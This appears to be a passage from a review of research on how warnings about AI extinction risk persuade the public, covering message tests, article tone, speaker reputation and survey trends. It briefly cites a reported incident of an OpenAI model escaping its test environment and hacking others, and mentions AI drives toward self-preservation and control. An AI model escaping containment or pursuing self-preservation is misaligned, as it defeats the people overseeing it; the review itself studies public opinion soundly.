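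Extinction may be the less persuasive part of the message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which they found most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The scientists had dropped the cosmic endowment but kept extinction, so this result counts against their version too. However, the method only ranks messages against one another, so a warning about extinction could persuade many people and still rank below one about their children.

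Speakers can also combine the themes. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its report *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as lost jobs, then describing an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turning to catastrophe. Focus groups can suggest such an order but are too small to measure how much it helps.

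An article's tone also affects how readers judge the risk. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, some of whom read a frightening, a hopeful or a mixed article about AI risk. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read no article. But readers found the frightening article less credible. Support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences in support between the three articles could be due to chance.

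### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested Gebru's complaint about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

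Reading the items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In one experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect disappeared in the next, larger experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than a catastrophe.

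This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It provides little evidence about governments and funders, who have limited money and time, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A ministry could hire staff to study extinction instead of discrimination even if voters still cared about discrimination.

### Nielsen's objection to rogue AI

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks people who warn about AI put too much weight on loss of control. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) treats it as a special case of a broader danger. Superintelligence could greatly speed up science, and scientific understanding helps people destroy as well as build. A cheap and simple technology that could end civilisation may be possible, and a superintelligence would find it sooner than people would.

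In a talk on why experts disagree, Nielsen argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and therefore wrongly dismiss existential risk. His example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. This would not require the machine to have goals of its own, so saying that AI is only a tool does not rebut his argument. Companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but he expects others to remove the safeguards or build models without them.

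Some survey results fit Nielsen's account. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, those who expected future AI to be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who already dismiss the risk may find the tool view appealing, however, which would produce the same pattern. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better than warnings about existential risk, but worse than those about jobs and children.

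Nielsen doesn't test whether his version persuades more people, and he admits that a few brief examples rarely change anyone's intuitions. His criticism applies more to Hinton than to Bengio, who included deliberate misuse as a separate term in his estimate of the risk.

### The reputation of the speaker

Hinton has said he wants to use his reputation as a scientist to show people that an AI takeover is not just science fiction. He evidently thinks people reject the idea partly because they know it from science fiction.

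In *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander likewise calls Russell's *Human Compatible* important as an artifact, because it proves that top scientists now consider AI safety worth a book. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served that purpose before, but Bostrom is a philosopher. Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and agreeing with it, partly because Russell is a famous professor.

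Alexander also noticed that Russell had changed the message. Russell starts with problems people already know, such as biased algorithms, and argues for a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, without very fast takeoffs or swarms of tiny robots. Some strange ideas remain, such as a passing mention of "humanity's cosmic endowment." So if the book persuaded more readers than Bostrom's, the reason could be either its author or its emphasis.

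In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, came closer to comparing speakers. It showed seven news items to separate groups of 50 Americans and questioned them before and after. Three of the items featured Russell, Yudkowsky and Hinton:

| Item | Became more aware of the risk | Rise in average estimate of the risk | Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
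| Russell on CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Yudkowsky in *Time* | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article about Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky did as well as Russell, and Hinton came last, which suggests that scientific reputation was not what mattered most. But the outlets differed too. Only 55% of the people who read the Fox article trusted Fox News, while more than 80% trusted CNN or *Time*. With 50 people in a group, each awareness figure could also be off by about 14 points either way. In a discussion of *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, a commenter who had worked on such research concluded that a leading AI professor on a trusted channel seems to work best. That is plausible, but these results are better evidence for using a trusted channel than for using a professor.

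Field gave each of his experts one of four texts at random, including an excerpt from Russell's 2014 reply to sceptics and an ordinary news story that didn't mention existential risk. They found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts measurably changed their opinions. Only 87 experts took part in this step, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

The same survey suggests that many experts were unfamiliar with the argument. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Yet 51% agreed with a plain version of it, that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The unfamiliar vocabulary may therefore have been more of an obstacle than the idea. If so, Russell's coffee robot example was a useful change even for his colleagues.

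Speakers who are not eminent AI scientists can also persuade people. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard and then answered questions from a physicist who raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who gave estimates before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

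Soares co-wrote the paper that reports these figures, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Harvard may also have given him some of the respectability that Russell gets from his textbook.

None of these studies gave people the same argument attributed to different authors. Researchers could easily test this by crediting one article to Hinton in half the copies and to Soares in the other half, then comparing how much each group of readers changed their minds.

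### What people had seen AI do

Since December 2022 the Observatory has also asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers without prompting was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. In 2026 it reached 34%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The measure is rough, and each survey recruits about 300 people from an online panel, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

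If the scientists had been the main cause, the share should have jumped after May 2023, when Hinton left Google and the extinction statement appeared. It rose by only three points in the following year, which could be chance. It had risen by five points in the four months after ChatGPT's first weeks, and it rose by ten during 2026, when models improved quickly and there were many news stories about AI systems misbehaving. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides.

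The timing therefore suggests that events raised concern more than the scientists did, but it doesn't settle the question. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development in March 2023, just before the second survey, and scientists were also speaking out more than ever in 2026. People may also have been worried all along, even if AI wasn't the first thing that came to mind. When pollsters ask directly, about 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that figure held steady between 2023 and 2025.

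Swoboda and colleagues credit ChatGPT with the surge of investment in AI and suggest that it increased concern about existential risk. Language models also prompted Hinton and Bengio to go public, so even someone persuaded entirely by Hinton was responding indirectly to what the models could do. A survey therefore can't fully separate the scientists' influence from that of the models.
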